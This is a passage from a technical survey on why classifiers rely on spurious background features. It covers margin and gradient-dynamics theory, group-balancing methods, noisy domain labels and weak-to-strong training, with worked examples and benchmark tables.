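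With limited data, a small penalty lowers test loss by making the weights less sensitive to label noise. Bombari and Mondelli assume uncorrelated core features of equal variance and many more examples than features. They prove that the λ with the lowest test loss on data like the training data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and increases with λ. A developer who tunes λ on such data will therefore choose a model that relies somewhat on the background.

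Large models can behave this way even when λ = 0. Bombari and Mondelli pass the inputs through a layer of random weights and a nonlinear function, as in the simulations above, and let the number of outputs grow faster than the number of examples. The resulting model makes nearly the same predictions as linear regression on the original inputs with a positive ridge penalty. This penalty is proportional to the ratio of inputs to training examples, and it is larger for more strongly nonlinear functions. With 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the penalty was about 0.05 for tanh, and the model relied on the spurious features. For a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005, and the model relied on them almost not at all.

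The penalty has the same origin as the w_c² + w_s² term in the max-margin problem. Like the noise features, the nonlinear part of the random layer gives each training example its own direction, almost orthogonal to those of the other examples. The model can then fit an example through that direction instead of putting more weight on the real features.

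## Which feature is learned first

In most of the examples so far, the core features were noisy, so using the background as extra evidence lowered the average error. When the core features determine the label by themselves, a classifier can ignore the background and make no mistakes, so that reason for using it disappears. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) ask why trained models rely on the background even then.

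To rule out other explanations, they study tasks that are as easy as possible. The core features predict the label perfectly and have the same distribution in training and testing. The background is a separate two-valued feature that is independent of the core features within each class. In the simplest such task, the core feature equals the label (±1) and the background feature, also ±1, matches the label in a fraction p_maj of the examples, so there are only four distinct points.

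With weights w_c and w_s on the two features, the margin is w_c + w_s on majority examples and w_c − w_s on minority examples. The smallest-norm weights that make both margins at least 1 are w_c = 1 and w_s = 0, however rare the minority groups are. So the max-margin classifier, which gradient descent approaches on separable data, ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues identify two reasons why classifiers trained in practice still use it.

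### Geometric skew

The four points don't reflect that some images of a class are harder than others. When Nagarajan and colleagues separated handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9 using 50,000 random features, the shortest separating weight vector grew longer as they added training images. They don't prove why, but suspect that larger samples contain rarer and harder examples. A small minority group is then easier to separate than the whole dataset, a gap they call a geometric skew.

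Suppose that the closest majority example has a core feature of size 1 and the closest minority example has one of size 2. The weights must now satisfy

w_c + w_s ≥ 1 and 2w_c − w_s ≥ 1.

Using the core feature alone requires w_c = 1, which gives a squared length of 1. The shortest solution that satisfies both conditions is w_c = 2/3 and w_s = 1/3, with a squared length of 5/9. Under this solution, a new minority example with a core feature of size 1 has a margin of only 1/3. If the core feature of the closest minority training example had size 3 or more, the shortest solution would be w_c = w_s = 1/2, and the new example would lie exactly on the boundary.

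The general argument is similar. Let L_all be the length of the shortest separator that uses only core features for the whole dataset, and let L_min be the length of the shortest such separator for the minority examples alone.

1. Double the minority separator and add a weight of 1 on the background. Minority examples get a margin of at least 2 − 1 = 1. Majority examples get at least 1 from the background, provided the minority separator doesn't put them on the wrong side. The squared length is 4L_min² + 1.
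2. A classifier with a background weight w_s below 1 needs a margin of at least 1 − w_s from its core features on every example, which costs a length of at least (1 − w_s)L_all.
3. The max-margin classifier can't be longer than the one in step 1, so w_s ≥ 1 − √(4L_min² + 1)/L_all.

When both lengths are large, this is roughly 1 − 2L_min/L_all. The summary version of the theorem takes the square root of the ratio, which makes it weaker than the bound in the proof. w_s is also at most L_all/L_min − 1, so the classifier ignores the background when there is no skew.

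Two mechanisms from the previous section are special cases. Each memorised example adds to the length of the weight vector, and the outermost points of a larger Gaussian cloud lie further from its mean.

To test the argument, Nagarajan and colleagues added a two-valued background feature, about a tenth as large as the core features, to the digits. They varied its correlation with the label from none to perfect in training, and reversed the correlation for every test image. The max-margin classifier's test accuracy fell as the training correlation rose.

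They also found a failure when colour and label were uncorrelated. They tinted photographs of cats and dogs at random, 99.9% of them bluish and the rest greenish. A ResNet's accuracy dropped by at least 20% on greenish test images. The greenish images are a rare domain in the sense used earlier, and the four-cloud model predicts that this does no harm. But the group means don't form a parallelogram here, because the tint moves the picture from one colour channel to another, which makes the difference between cats and dogs a different vector in each domain.

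### Statistical skew

Even without a geometric skew, gradient descent may take too long to reach the max-margin solution. The four-point task shows this exactly. Nagarajan and colleagues use the exponential loss, the average of e^(−margin), and very small steps starting from zero weights. The majority margin m₊ then grows at the rate 2p_maj·e^(−m₊), which means that e^(m₊) grows at a constant rate. The same holds for the minority margin m₋, with 1 − p_maj in place of p_maj. If t is the number of steps times the learning rate,

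m₊ = log(1 + 2p_maj t), m₋ = log(1 + 2(1 − p_maj)t).

The weights are w_c = (m₊ + m₋)/2 and w_s = (m₊ − m₋)/2. At the very start their ratio w_s/w_c is 2p_maj − 1, which is the correlation ρ. For p_maj = 0.95:

| t | Majority margin | Minority margin | w_s/w_c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 2.4 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 0.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 0.11 |

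The gap between the margins approaches log 19 ≈ 2.94, which is also the upper limit on the background's contribution to the exact log-odds. The background weight therefore rises towards 1.47. The ratio of the background weight to the core weight shrinks only because the core weight grows like log t, so the ratio would not fall to 0.01 until t reached about 10⁶⁴.

For any easy task without a geometric skew, Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the background's relative contribution shrinks at this 1/log t rate, multiplied by a factor that is zero when background and label are uncorrelated and rises with their correlation. The remaining contribution need not cause errors by itself. The minority margin in the table is always positive, so the classifier fails only on new examples with a weaker core feature or a stronger background.

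The effect is harder to isolate in a network, because real data usually have both skews. Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of each image in a dataset, one with a background cue that agreed with the label and one with a cue that didn't. They then repeated the agreeing copies until these outnumbered the others 10 to 1. Repeating a point can't change the max-margin classifier, so the datasets with and without repetition differ only in statistical skew. Both a fully connected network trained on digits and a ResNet trained on CIFAR10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, relied more on the cue when trained on the repeated data. The CIFAR10 test used only 5,000 distinct images, so overall accuracy was low.

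### The first step in the Gaussian model

The ratio at the start of that table has a counterpart in the Gaussian mixture. When all weights are zero, every score is zero and every example has the same residual. The first gradient step is then proportional to the average of yx, which in the balanced case is ½Δ_pool. So after one step, under squared, logistic or exponential loss,

**w ∝ Δ_core + ρΔ_spur.**

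At this point, a minority example has the same weight in the gradient as a majority one. Minority examples develop larger residuals only after the classifier begins to rely on the background, and these larger residuals lower κ in the converged solution.

Unlike the converged solution, the direction after one step contains no Σ⁻¹, because one step doesn't adjust for noise. If the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, κ starts at ρ. In the running example (δ_c = δ_s = 2, α = 0.025), longer training under squared loss barely helps, lowering κ from 0.90 to 0.76 and minority error from 47.0% to 42.3%.

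Training time matters much more when the core features are nearly perfect. Take δ_c = 8, so that a core-only classifier misclassifies about 3 examples in 100,000, with δ_s = 10 and ρ = 0.9 as before. Gradient descent on squared loss can be solved exactly, with time measured as the number of steps times twice the learning rate:

| Time | κ | Minority error |
|---|---|---|
| First step | 0.90 | 86% |
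| 0.05 | 0.78 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 19% |
| 0.5 | 0.26 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.25% |
| Converged | 0.16 | 0.15% |

Majority error is practically zero from the first step, but minority error takes longer to fall. Training with squared loss fits each principal direction of the data at a rate proportional to the variance along it, and here those variances are 40.1 and 2.9. The wide direction runs almost exactly from one majority cloud to the other, so fitting it is enough to classify the majority groups. Classifying the minority groups also requires fitting the narrow direction, which takes about 14 times as long. A developer who stopped training when average accuracy levelled off could stop far too early for the minority groups.

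Early training does not always favor the background. In the 2020 simulations by Sagawa and colleagues, the core features are much noisier than the spurious ones but have equally large mean differences. The first training step gives both nearly equal weights because it does not depend on the noise. The minority error after that step is 46%, compared with 99.9% for ERM trained to convergence.

### Margin speeds

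The first step also shows which groups improve at first. For core and spurious differences at right angles, using ordinary lengths, the average margin initially changes at a rate proportional to

- |Δ_core|² + ρ|Δ_spur|² in the majority groups
- |Δ_core|² − ρ|Δ_spur|² in the minority groups.

Minority examples therefore get worse at the start whenever ρ|Δ_spur|² exceeds |Δ_core|², as in the example above, where 0.9 × 100 = 90 is greater than 64. Under squared loss, the minority groups still recover with enough training, because κδ_s² can't exceed about 19 at this correlation, far below the δ_c² of 64.

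Fazla and Hashemi (2026) derive the same pair of speeds for very wide networks in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They use the neural tangent kernel, an approximation in which such a network behaves like a linear model on fixed features. They assume that separate parts of the network process the bird and the background, and that the bird part's kernel depends only on the label, with strength β_c, and the background part's only on the domain, with strength β_s. Under logistic loss, the initial speeds are (β_c + ρβ_s)/2 for majority examples and (β_c − ρβ_s)/2 for minority examples. In the linear case, β_c and β_s are a quarter of the squared lengths above, so the results agree.

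Fazla and Hashemi's check on synthetic data is less convincing. The inputs are β_c y and β_s times the domain, so the kernel strengths are β_c² and β_s². The correct condition therefore compares ρβ_s² with β_c², but they still compare ρβ_s with β_c. With ρ = 0.5 and β_s = 1.5β_c, their condition predicts that minority examples improve at first (ρβ_s/β_c = 0.75 < 1), whereas the correct one predicts that they get worse (ρβ_s²/β_c² = 1.125 > 1).

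They also trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds. Every few epochs, they recorded its scores for pictures of landbirds on land, showing it the whole picture, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background alone settled much faster than those for the bird alone. This fits the theory, but the theorem covers only the start of training, so it doesn't support their further claim that the background's effect stays visible throughout.

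### When the favoured group changes

*Bias in Motion* (Jain, Nobahari and colleagues) analyzes a linear classifier throughout training. The data come from two Gaussian clusters, one per domain, and within each cluster a linear rule determines the label exactly. Training uses each example once, for a single gradient step on the squared loss. As the number of features grows, random fluctuations average out, and a few equations with explicit solutions describe how the classifier changes during training.

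For spurious correlation, they give both clusters the same labelling rule, variance and share of the data, and place the cluster centres slightly to either side of the rule's boundary. The domain then predicts the label imperfectly. With v for the squared length of the shift from the origin to a cluster centre, Δ for the variance within a cluster and η for twice the learning rate, the two relevant timescales are

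- 1/(η(v + Δ)) for aligning with the direction between the clusters
- 1/(ηΔ) for aligning with the labelling rule.

The total variance is v + Δ along the line between the clusters and Δ in other directions, so the classifier fits the line between the clusters first, as in the table above. In the paper's example, v is 16, Δ is 0.1, and the domain alone gives the right label for 90% of examples. The classifier fits the line between the clusters on a timescale 161 times shorter than for the other directions. It therefore aligns almost perfectly with the domain at first, and turns towards the true rule much later.

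The clusters can also differ in size and variance. Suppose both are centred on the origin and their labelling rules differ slightly. At first, loss falls faster in the cluster with the larger variance, whatever its share of the data. In the end, if the learning rate is small, the cluster with the larger product of share and standard deviation has the lower loss. In one of the paper's examples, 80% of the data is in a cluster with variance 0.1 and 20% is in a cluster with variance 1. Loss initially falls about three times as fast in the smaller cluster, but the larger cluster ends with the lower loss because its product is 0.25, compared with 0.20 for the smaller one.

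This switch appears in the squared loss but not in the misclassification rate. For a cluster centred on the origin, the misclassification rate depends only on the angle between the classifier and the cluster's rule. In the solutions that Jain and colleagues derive, a classifier that starts from zero keeps its alignments with the two rules in a constant ratio, so the larger cluster has the lower misclassification rate throughout training. The squared loss switches because the weight vector grows, soon reaching a good length for the high-variance cluster and then becoming too long for it.

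Moving the clusters apart adds an earlier phase, in which the classifier has lower loss on the cluster with the larger share of the data and the more one-sided labels. The cluster with the lower loss can then change twice during training. In one example, 75% of the data come from a cluster with variance 0.1 and the rest from one with variance 0.5. The loss is lower on the larger cluster at first, then on the smaller one, then on the larger one again.

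Jain and colleagues reproduced both patterns with a small network trained to detect whether digits were rotated, using image brightness as a stand-in for variance. On CIFAR10, changing the clusters' shares barely affected the learning curves until late in training.

In the balanced four-cloud model, the two *domains* always have equal error rates, because the clouds have the same shape and the means are symmetric. Switches like these require unequal variances or sizes, which the model leaves out. But the order of the timescales carries over, since it depends only on the spread of the data in each direction.

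### A simple cue against a harder rule

In all these results the core features enter linearly, and the background is learned first because it is larger or more widely spread. The background can also be learned first because it is simpler, as LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove for a network with one hidden layer in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*.

Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). The third number, the cue, agrees with the label except in a share λ of examples, which is 2α in the notation used here. The remaining numbers are noise. Neither of the first two numbers is correlated with the label by itself, so each has the same mean in both classes. The core difference is therefore zero, and a linear classifier could learn only the cue.

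The network can represent XOR exactly. Each hidden neuron computes max(0, wᵀx) and multiplies the result by an output weight. LaBonte and Muthukumar train both layers together with logistic loss and fresh examples at every step, so the network has no fixed training set to memorise. Training has three phases:

1. In a very short first phase, the sign of each neuron's weight on the cue comes to match the sign of its output weight.
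2. The weight on the cue then grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to ½ − λ, which is ρ/2. The XOR weights grow too, but with a much smaller head start. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions follow the cue on almost all inputs.
3. Once majority examples have large margins, growth of the cue slows. The same large margins shrink the gradient that would teach the network XOR, so the XOR weights hardly grow.

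In the third phase, the cue blocks the network from learning the core features, whereas in the linear examples the classifier only learned them late. For very strong correlations, LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that accuracy approaches 100% on majority examples and 0% on minority examples as d grows. This is still true after about as many steps as the network would need to learn XOR without the cue.

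"Very strong" here means that the minority share λ shrinks faster than 1/log d. The proof requires this because the cue stops growing when its typical margin reaches log((1 − λ)/λ), the same cap as in the exact log-odds. If λ stays fixed, training eventually reaches that cap and the suppression stops getting stronger.

Simulations with d = 100 and ten neurons suggest that what happens next depends on the minority share. With a share of 10%, the cue dominated and the XOR weights stayed small. With larger shares, several neurons learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both kinds of example correctly. Some neurons specialised in XOR while others kept the cue, as *Complexity Matters* had found in earlier experiments.

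For a fixed minority share, there is so far only a calculation for a single idealised neuron, not a proof. In that calculation, the XOR weight grows at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)log((1 − λ)/λ) once the cue has reached its limit. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01, it overtakes the cue after a time (steps times learning rate) of about 11 for a minority share of 25%, 18 for 5% and 103 for 0.5%.

These inputs are corners of a cube, not Gaussian clouds, and no choice of means in the four-cloud model produces an XOR rule. The calculation for the first step still applies, so in both settings the initial pull towards the background is proportional to ρ.

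## Tests on balanced data and trained networks

In the Gaussian model, ERM does badly on minority groups mainly because ρ isn't zero, so setting ρ to 0 with the same features should remove most of the gap between groups. In the running example, this lowers minority error from 42.3% to 15.9%, the same as majority error. A clean test has to hold the features fixed, because a network trained on balanced data from the start learns different features, and the model has no formula for that change.

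### Three ways to set ρ to zero

In Waterbirds, downsampling keeps 56 images from each group. Upweighting keeps all 4,795 but multiplies the loss on each waterbird on land by 4,795/(4 × 56) = 21.4 and the loss on each landbird on land by 4,795/(4 × 3,498) = 0.34. Each group's weights then add up to 1,199.

As shown earlier, the two methods have the same solution when data are unlimited. Welfert and colleagues point out that upweighting with an ℓ1 penalty (a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which sets many weights to zero) therefore matches deep feature reweighting. This popular method downsamples the data and then retrains the last layer with the same penalty.

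Mixing within a class works differently. It averages two images of the same class, with weight λ on the one from domain R and 1 − λ on the one from domain G. The mean of such a mixture is

c + (y/2)Δ_core + (λ − ½)Δ_spur.

Since λ has the same distribution in both classes, the position along Δ_spur carries no information about the label. The difference between the class means is then Δ_core, as it is with balanced groups.

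### The simulation

In the two-feature simulation by Welfert and colleagues, each minority group has 1/64 of the data. For this setup, the closed form gave a worst-group error of 18.6% for ERM and 0.26% for the core-only rule, which balanced training learns.

In the paper's plots, all three balancing methods have lower worst-group error than ERM, and their errors converge to a common value as the sample grows. Downsampling does worse than the other two in very small samples, where discarding data does the most harm. With 10,000 examples, ERM's error falls to the level of the other methods as the minority share approaches 1/4. The closed form implies that most of this drop occurs at small shares, with ERM's error at 49% for a share of 1/128, 19% for 1/64, 4.6% for 1/32 and 1.3% for 1/16.

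The estimated weights also approach their theoretical values at a similar rate for every method. The sampling bounds predict this because, at a fixed minority share, the smallest group grows in proportion to the whole dataset, so the bounds for ERM and downsampling differ only by a constant factor. Welfert and colleagues instead take the similar rates as a sign that their bounds could be tighter.

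The simulated data are built to satisfy every assumption of the model, so they test the algebra but can't show whether real features behave this way.

### Retraining the last layer

For real images, Welfert and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on each dataset's training split, froze its features and fitted a new last layer on the validation split. The new layer was a logistic regression with a strong ℓ1 penalty. CMNIST is a set of handwritten digits in which colour is the domain and the label says whether the digit is below 5. Worst-group errors, averaged over ten runs, were:

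| Last layer fitted by | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 9.1% | 56.7% | 14.5% |
| Downsampling | 7.0% | 19.3% | 9.9% |
| Upweighting | 5.4% | 21.7% | 10.0% |
| Mixing within a class | 6.2% | 22.9% | 10.0% |

Balancing helps on all three datasets, and the three methods give similar results. But "ERM" here means an unweighted last layer fitted to the validation split, where domain and label aren't always correlated as they are in the training split. The counts in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, show that half the birds of each type in the Waterbirds validation split are on each background, so ρ is already 0. The improvement from 14.5% to about 10% must therefore have another cause, and the obvious candidate is that only 23% of the birds are waterbirds.

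The follow-up also balanced the classes alone, which allows a sharper test. Its worst-group errors with downsampling were:

| | CMNIST | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| *r₁ − r₀ in the validation split* | *0.80* | *0.43* | *0.00* |
| *Share of the rarer class* | *49%* | *15%* | *23%* |
| Unweighted | 8.2% | 55.7% | 12.7% |
| Classes balanced | 8.5% | 25.5% | 8.6% |
| Groups balanced | 4.3% | 14.0% | 7.9% |

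The model predicts a different pattern for each column, and the results match all three. CMNIST has correlation but almost no class imbalance, and only group balancing helps. Waterbirds has class imbalance but no correlation, and nearly all the improvement comes from class balancing. CelebA has both, and both class and group balancing help. About 70% of CelebA's improvement comes from balancing the classes, so the drop from 56.7% to around 20% in the first table is much larger than the effect of removing the correlation.

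Downsampling and upweighting differ mainly in how much their results vary. On CelebA, downsampling's error had a standard deviation of 3.1 points across runs because it depends on which images are kept, whereas upweighting gave the same result every time. When Stromberg and colleagues averaged the weights from ten downsampled fits, CelebA error fell from 15.9% to 12.7% and its standard deviation fell from 3.3 points to 0.5.

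### Training the whole network

Earlier comparisons mostly applied balancing while the whole network trained. Yao and colleagues reported these worst-group accuracies in 2022:

| | CMNIST | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.0% | 63.7% | 47.8% | 56.0% |
| Ordinary mixup | 3.1% | 56.2% | 46.4% | 67.2% |
| Mixup within each group | 24.0% | 68.0% | 58.3% | 69.2% |
| Upweighting | 66.0% | 88.0% | 83.3% | 69.2% |
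| LISA (selective mixing) | 73.3% | 89.2% | 89.3% | 72.6% |

The two mixup controls test the Gaussian model, which makes a prediction for each. Ordinary mixup should learn what ERM learns. On the three image datasets it does no better than ERM, except for a 3-point gain on CMNIST, but it does beat ERM on CivilComments. Mixing within each group doesn't change the group shares, but it shrinks the noise around each group's mean, which lowers κ slightly. In the running example, with λ uniform, minority error should fall from 42.3% to 40.3%. The measured gains are larger, from 4 points on Waterbirds to 24 on CMNIST.

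Yao and colleagues also measured whether the scores depend on the domain, by comparing the two domains' score distributions within each class. On Waterbirds, the average divergence between them was 1.89 for ERM and 0.13 for LISA. If the scores were normal with equal variance, this divergence would be a quarter of the squared shift between domains, measured in standard deviations. The background would then have shifted ERM's score by about 2.7 standard deviations and LISA's by 0.7. This measure comes closer to testing the mechanism than accuracy does, because in the Gaussian mixture model this shift causes the gap between groups.

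A larger comparison came in 2025 from Park and colleagues, as part of testing SCER, their penalty on a network's features. It adds MetaShift, a cats-and-dogs dataset in which most cats are indoors and most dogs outdoors. Worst-group accuracies were:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1% | 62.6% | 82.6% | 30.9% |
| Resampling | 77.7% | 87.4% | 85.6% | 72.2% |
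| Reweighting | 86.9% | 89.7% | 85.6% | 73.4% |
| LISA | 88.7% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 73.2% |
| GroupDRO | 78.6% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| SCER | 91.2% | 91.4% | 86.7% | 73.6% |

Every balancing method beats ERM on every dataset. But resampling and reweighting differ by 9 points on Waterbirds, although they would have the same population solution if both balance by group. A network trained for a limited time on a few thousand images evidently doesn't reach that solution. Park and colleagues describe reweighting as class-based, but the digit classes are already about equal in size, so weighting by class alone could hardly have raised accuracy from 30.9% to 73.4%.

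SCER's lead on Waterbirds is also smaller than it appears in the table. SCER builds on GroupDRO and beats it by 12.6 points, but the gap falls to 1.0 point (91.7% against 90.7%) when GroupDRO stops training early. Many of the baseline results in the table come from other papers, so the methods did not all run under the same conditions.

### Varying the correlation

Park and colleagues also varied how often colour agrees with the label in the training digits:

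| Agreement | ρ | Images in smallest group | ERM | Resampling | GroupDRO | SCER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.60 | 3,002 | 30.9% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 73.6% |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1,469 | 7.8% | 70.8% | 72.7% | 73.0% |
| 95% | 0.90 | 731 | 10.1% | 70.7% | 70.7% | 72.8% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 138 | 8.5% | 45.4% | 38.7% | 56.0% |

In this dataset 25% of the labels are wrong at random, so shape alone predicts the label 75% of the time. This is about the best worst-group accuracy anyone can expect, and the balancing methods come close to it when agreement is 80%.

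For ERM, colour is better evidence than shape in every row. At 80% agreement, colour contributes log 4 ≈ 1.39 to the log-odds and shape only log 3 ≈ 1.10, so the classifier with the lowest average error follows colour whenever the two conflict and gets every minority image wrong. ERM did the same in Yao and colleagues' experiments, which also used 80% agreement. Park and colleagues' ERM scores stay above zero, perhaps because they chose each method's hyperparameters and checkpoint by worst-group accuracy, which favours networks that rely less on colour.

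ERM's accuracy drops between the first two rows and then changes by less than the variation between runs. In the last row, its accuracy also differs widely between the two minority groups, whereas the balanced model gives both the same error. Minority groups make up 90% of the digits in the test set, and ERM's average accuracy on the whole set was 50.7%. Since its accuracy on the worst group was 8.5%, its accuracy on the other minority group must have been over 80%, so these networks were mostly predicting a single class.

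The balancing methods perform well until agreement reaches 99%, when their performance drops sharply. With unlimited data, their solution wouldn't depend on the minority share, so the drop reflects the shortage of minority images (the smallest group has only 138).

Park and colleagues also tested the methods with one minority group removed entirely. Resampling fell to 16.3% and LISA to 13.5%, since neither can use a group that has no examples, while SCER still reached 59.6%. A possible explanation is that three corners of the parallelogram determine the fourth, so the three remaining groups are enough to find both the core and the spurious difference.

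### Why ERM scores differ between papers

These are ERM's worst-group accuracies as different papers give them:

| | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues (2019) | 60.0% | | |
| Yao and colleagues | 63.7% | 47.8% | 0.0% |
| Park and colleagues | 69.1% | 62.6% | 30.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | |
| Welfert and colleagues | 85.5% | 43.3% | 90.9% |
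| Stromberg and colleagues | 87.4% | 44.3% | 91.8% |

In the last two rows, the last layer is refitted to the validation split. This raises the Waterbirds score because domain and label are uncorrelated in that split, but it doesn't help on CelebA, where they are as correlated in the validation images as in the training images.

Model selection also affects how biased a network is. Idrissi and colleagues and Park and colleagues both tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. Park and colleagues took their Waterbirds and CelebA figures from the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Tuning for average accuracy instead will usually produce a more biased network.

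For the digits, the main difference is label noise. Welfert and colleagues used a stronger correlation than Yao and colleagues (90% agreement against 80%), yet their ERM classified 90.9% of the worst group correctly, while Yao and colleagues' ERM classified none of it correctly. Welfert and colleagues' error rates are too low for a quarter of their labels to be wrong. No method tested by Yao and colleagues exceeded 74% accuracy, which suggests the same 25% noise as in Park and colleagues' version. When shape determines the label almost perfectly, ERM gains little from using colour. In the Gaussian model, this corresponds to a large δ_c.

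An ERM score is therefore only comparable with other scores from the same paper.

### Noisy domain labels

Downsampling and upweighting both need to know each example's domain. Suppose that a fraction ε of the domain labels are wrong, at random. Stromberg and colleagues show that the apparent share of each minority group becomes

α′ = (1 − ε)α + ε(½ − α),

because majority examples with the wrong domain label land in it. With α = 0.025 and ε = 0.05, both terms are 0.02375, so half of each apparent minority group really belongs to the majority. Balancing the apparent groups leaves each true minority group with a share of

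¼ [ (1 − ε)α/α′ + εα/(½ − α′) ],

which is only 12.6% instead of 25%. For the running example:

| Wrong domain labels | True minority share after balancing | Remaining ρ | Minority error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25% | 0 | 15.9% |
| 5% | 12.6% | 0.50 | 24.5% |
| 10% | 8.2% | 0.67 | 30.2% |
| 20% | 4.7% | 0.81 | 36.9% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 0.90 | 42.3% |

At 50% noise, the domain labels carry no information and balancing has no effect. The accompanying theorem covers both downsampling and upweighting. It assumes orthogonal differences and equal covariances, but the distributions don't have to be normal as long as their projections onto a line are symmetric and have a strictly increasing distribution function.

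On real features, the effect of noisy domain labels depends on the retraining split, much as the model predicts. In Waterbirds, where the split already has ρ = 0, 20% noise made no clear difference. In CelebA, the same noise raised downsampling's worst-group error from 14.0% to 21.2%. Downsampling with completely random domain labels would still balance the CelebA classes, so as noise increases, the error should approach the 25.5% for class balancing rather than the 55.7% for no balancing.

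On MultiNLI, the sentence-pair dataset, 10% noise removed nearly all the benefit of balancing, raising error from 26.8% to 34.1%, compared with about 34.6% without balancing. The rarest group is entailments with a negation word. The validation split has 613 of these and 26,949 entailments without one. At 10% noise, only 17% of the examples that appear to be in the rare group belong there.

CMNIST comes close enough to the balanced model for a numerical check. Its counts give α = 0.049. Two measured errors, 4.3% with clean balancing and 8.2% with none, fix the two unknown distances at δ_c ≈ 3.4 and δ_s ≈ 1.7 (for squared loss and orthogonal differences). The errors in between are then predictions:

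| Wrong domain labels | Predicted | Downsampling | Upweighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 5.8% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 15% | 6.4% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| 20% | 6.9% | 6.9% | 6.9% |

The predictions agree well with the measurements, and a straight line from 4.3% at no noise to 8.2% at 50% noise would give only 5.8% in the last row. This is still a weak test of the formulas, because both ends of the curve were set from the measurements and the errors span less than 4 percentage points. The fitted δ_s also implies that the best linear classifier could identify a digit's colour from the features only about 80% of the time, which seems low for red and green digits.

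A proper test of the formulas would measure δ_c, δ_s and the overlap from a network's features, then predict each group's error without using the observed errors. None of these papers does this, so their results support the direction of the effects but don't show that the formulas predict a given network's error rates.

Stromberg and colleagues recommend ignoring domain labels when they are unreliable. They train a linear classifier with a strong ℓ1 penalty, treat its mistakes as minority examples, and give those examples more weight in a second fit. On CelebA, the method's worst-group error is 16.5% at any noise level, which is lower than with either form of group balancing once 10% of the domain labels are wrong. The method still uses some domain labels, because its settings were tuned on a small set with correct ones.

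### Do the groups have the same covariance?

As explained at the start, Park and colleagues cite weak evidence for the Gaussian model. Some features can't be exactly normal anyway, such as the inputs to the last layer of a ResNet-50, which are never negative because they are averages of non-negative numbers.

The error formulas rely on a weaker assumption, that the *score*, a weighted sum of features, is roughly normal within each group. A sum over hundreds of weakly related features is often roughly normal. The ℓ1 penalty makes this less likely, since it can leave only a few features in the sum.

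The assumption that all groups share a covariance matrix has less support. LaBonte and colleagues compared the eigenvalues of each group's covariance matrix, which measure the variance along its principal directions. Within each class, the minority group had larger eigenvalues, although the group with the lowest accuracy did not always have the largest overall. In a December 2025 master's thesis at Georgia Tech, Zhang also found larger top eigenvalues in minority groups, in experiments on Waterbirds, CelebA, CivilComments and MultiNLI.

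Unequal covariances leave a gap in error between groups even at ρ = 0. The core-only classifier in the running example has a margin of 1 in every group. If the variance of its score is 50% higher in the minority groups, their error is Φ(−1/√1.5) = 20.7%, against 15.9% for the majority. Balancing would still remove most of the original gap.

The top eigenvalue is the variance along a group's widest direction, and extra variance there does no harm if the classifier gives that direction no weight. Zhang interprets the imbalance as a deeper geometric cause of the disparity between groups. It could also be a result of pooled training, if the network learns to represent the common groups more compactly because they appear more often in the training data.

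In the thesis, Zhang attributes the success of last-layer retraining mainly to better group balance in the retraining data, even when no group labels are available, and not to neural collapse or convergence to the max-margin classifier. This supports the model's main prediction.

### When a weaker model supplies the labels

So far the labels have come from people or from the dataset's construction. In weak-to-strong training, they come from a weaker model (the teacher) and are used to train a stronger pre-trained model (the student), which often ends up more accurate than its teacher. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (accepted at ICLR 2026), Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study how this training works when minority groups are rare. These groups can be rare in the labelled data that train the teacher, where their share is η_ℓ, or in the unlabelled data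 that the teacher labels for the student, where their share is η_u.

Their theory uses regression, so the label is a number, a linear function of normally distributed core features plus noise. A separate group feature is also normally distributed, and its mean depends on whether the background is typical for the object. Both models can represent the true function, but the teacher's features mix core and group information in more ways than the student's. The teacher therefore has more coefficients to estimate, and some of its errors take a form that the student can't reproduce.

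If the minority shares η_u and η_ℓ are equal, the student always beats the teacher once it has enough teacher-labelled data. If they differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited data, and its advantage tends to shrink as (η_u − η_ℓ)² grows. An analogy with regression helps explain the square, because the variance of a fitted line grows with the squared distance from the average of the data used to fit it. Changing the minority share moves the average of the group feature by an amount proportional to η_u − η_ℓ, so the student learns from data where the teacher's labels are less reliable.

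If the teacher learned from data with few minority examples, balancing only the unlabelled data widens the mismatch between the two datasets and can reduce what the student gains. This result concerns the student's advantage over its teacher, so it doesn't show which choice gives the lowest worst-group error.

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic regression problems and on classification benchmarks that include Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces) and ImageNet-9 (objects against varied backgrounds), with ten teacher–student pairs. The results agreed with the theory. For cases where the shares differ widely, they propose retraining the student on the examples it is most confident about, using a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. The method needs no group labels and consistently outperformed ordinary weak-to-strong training.
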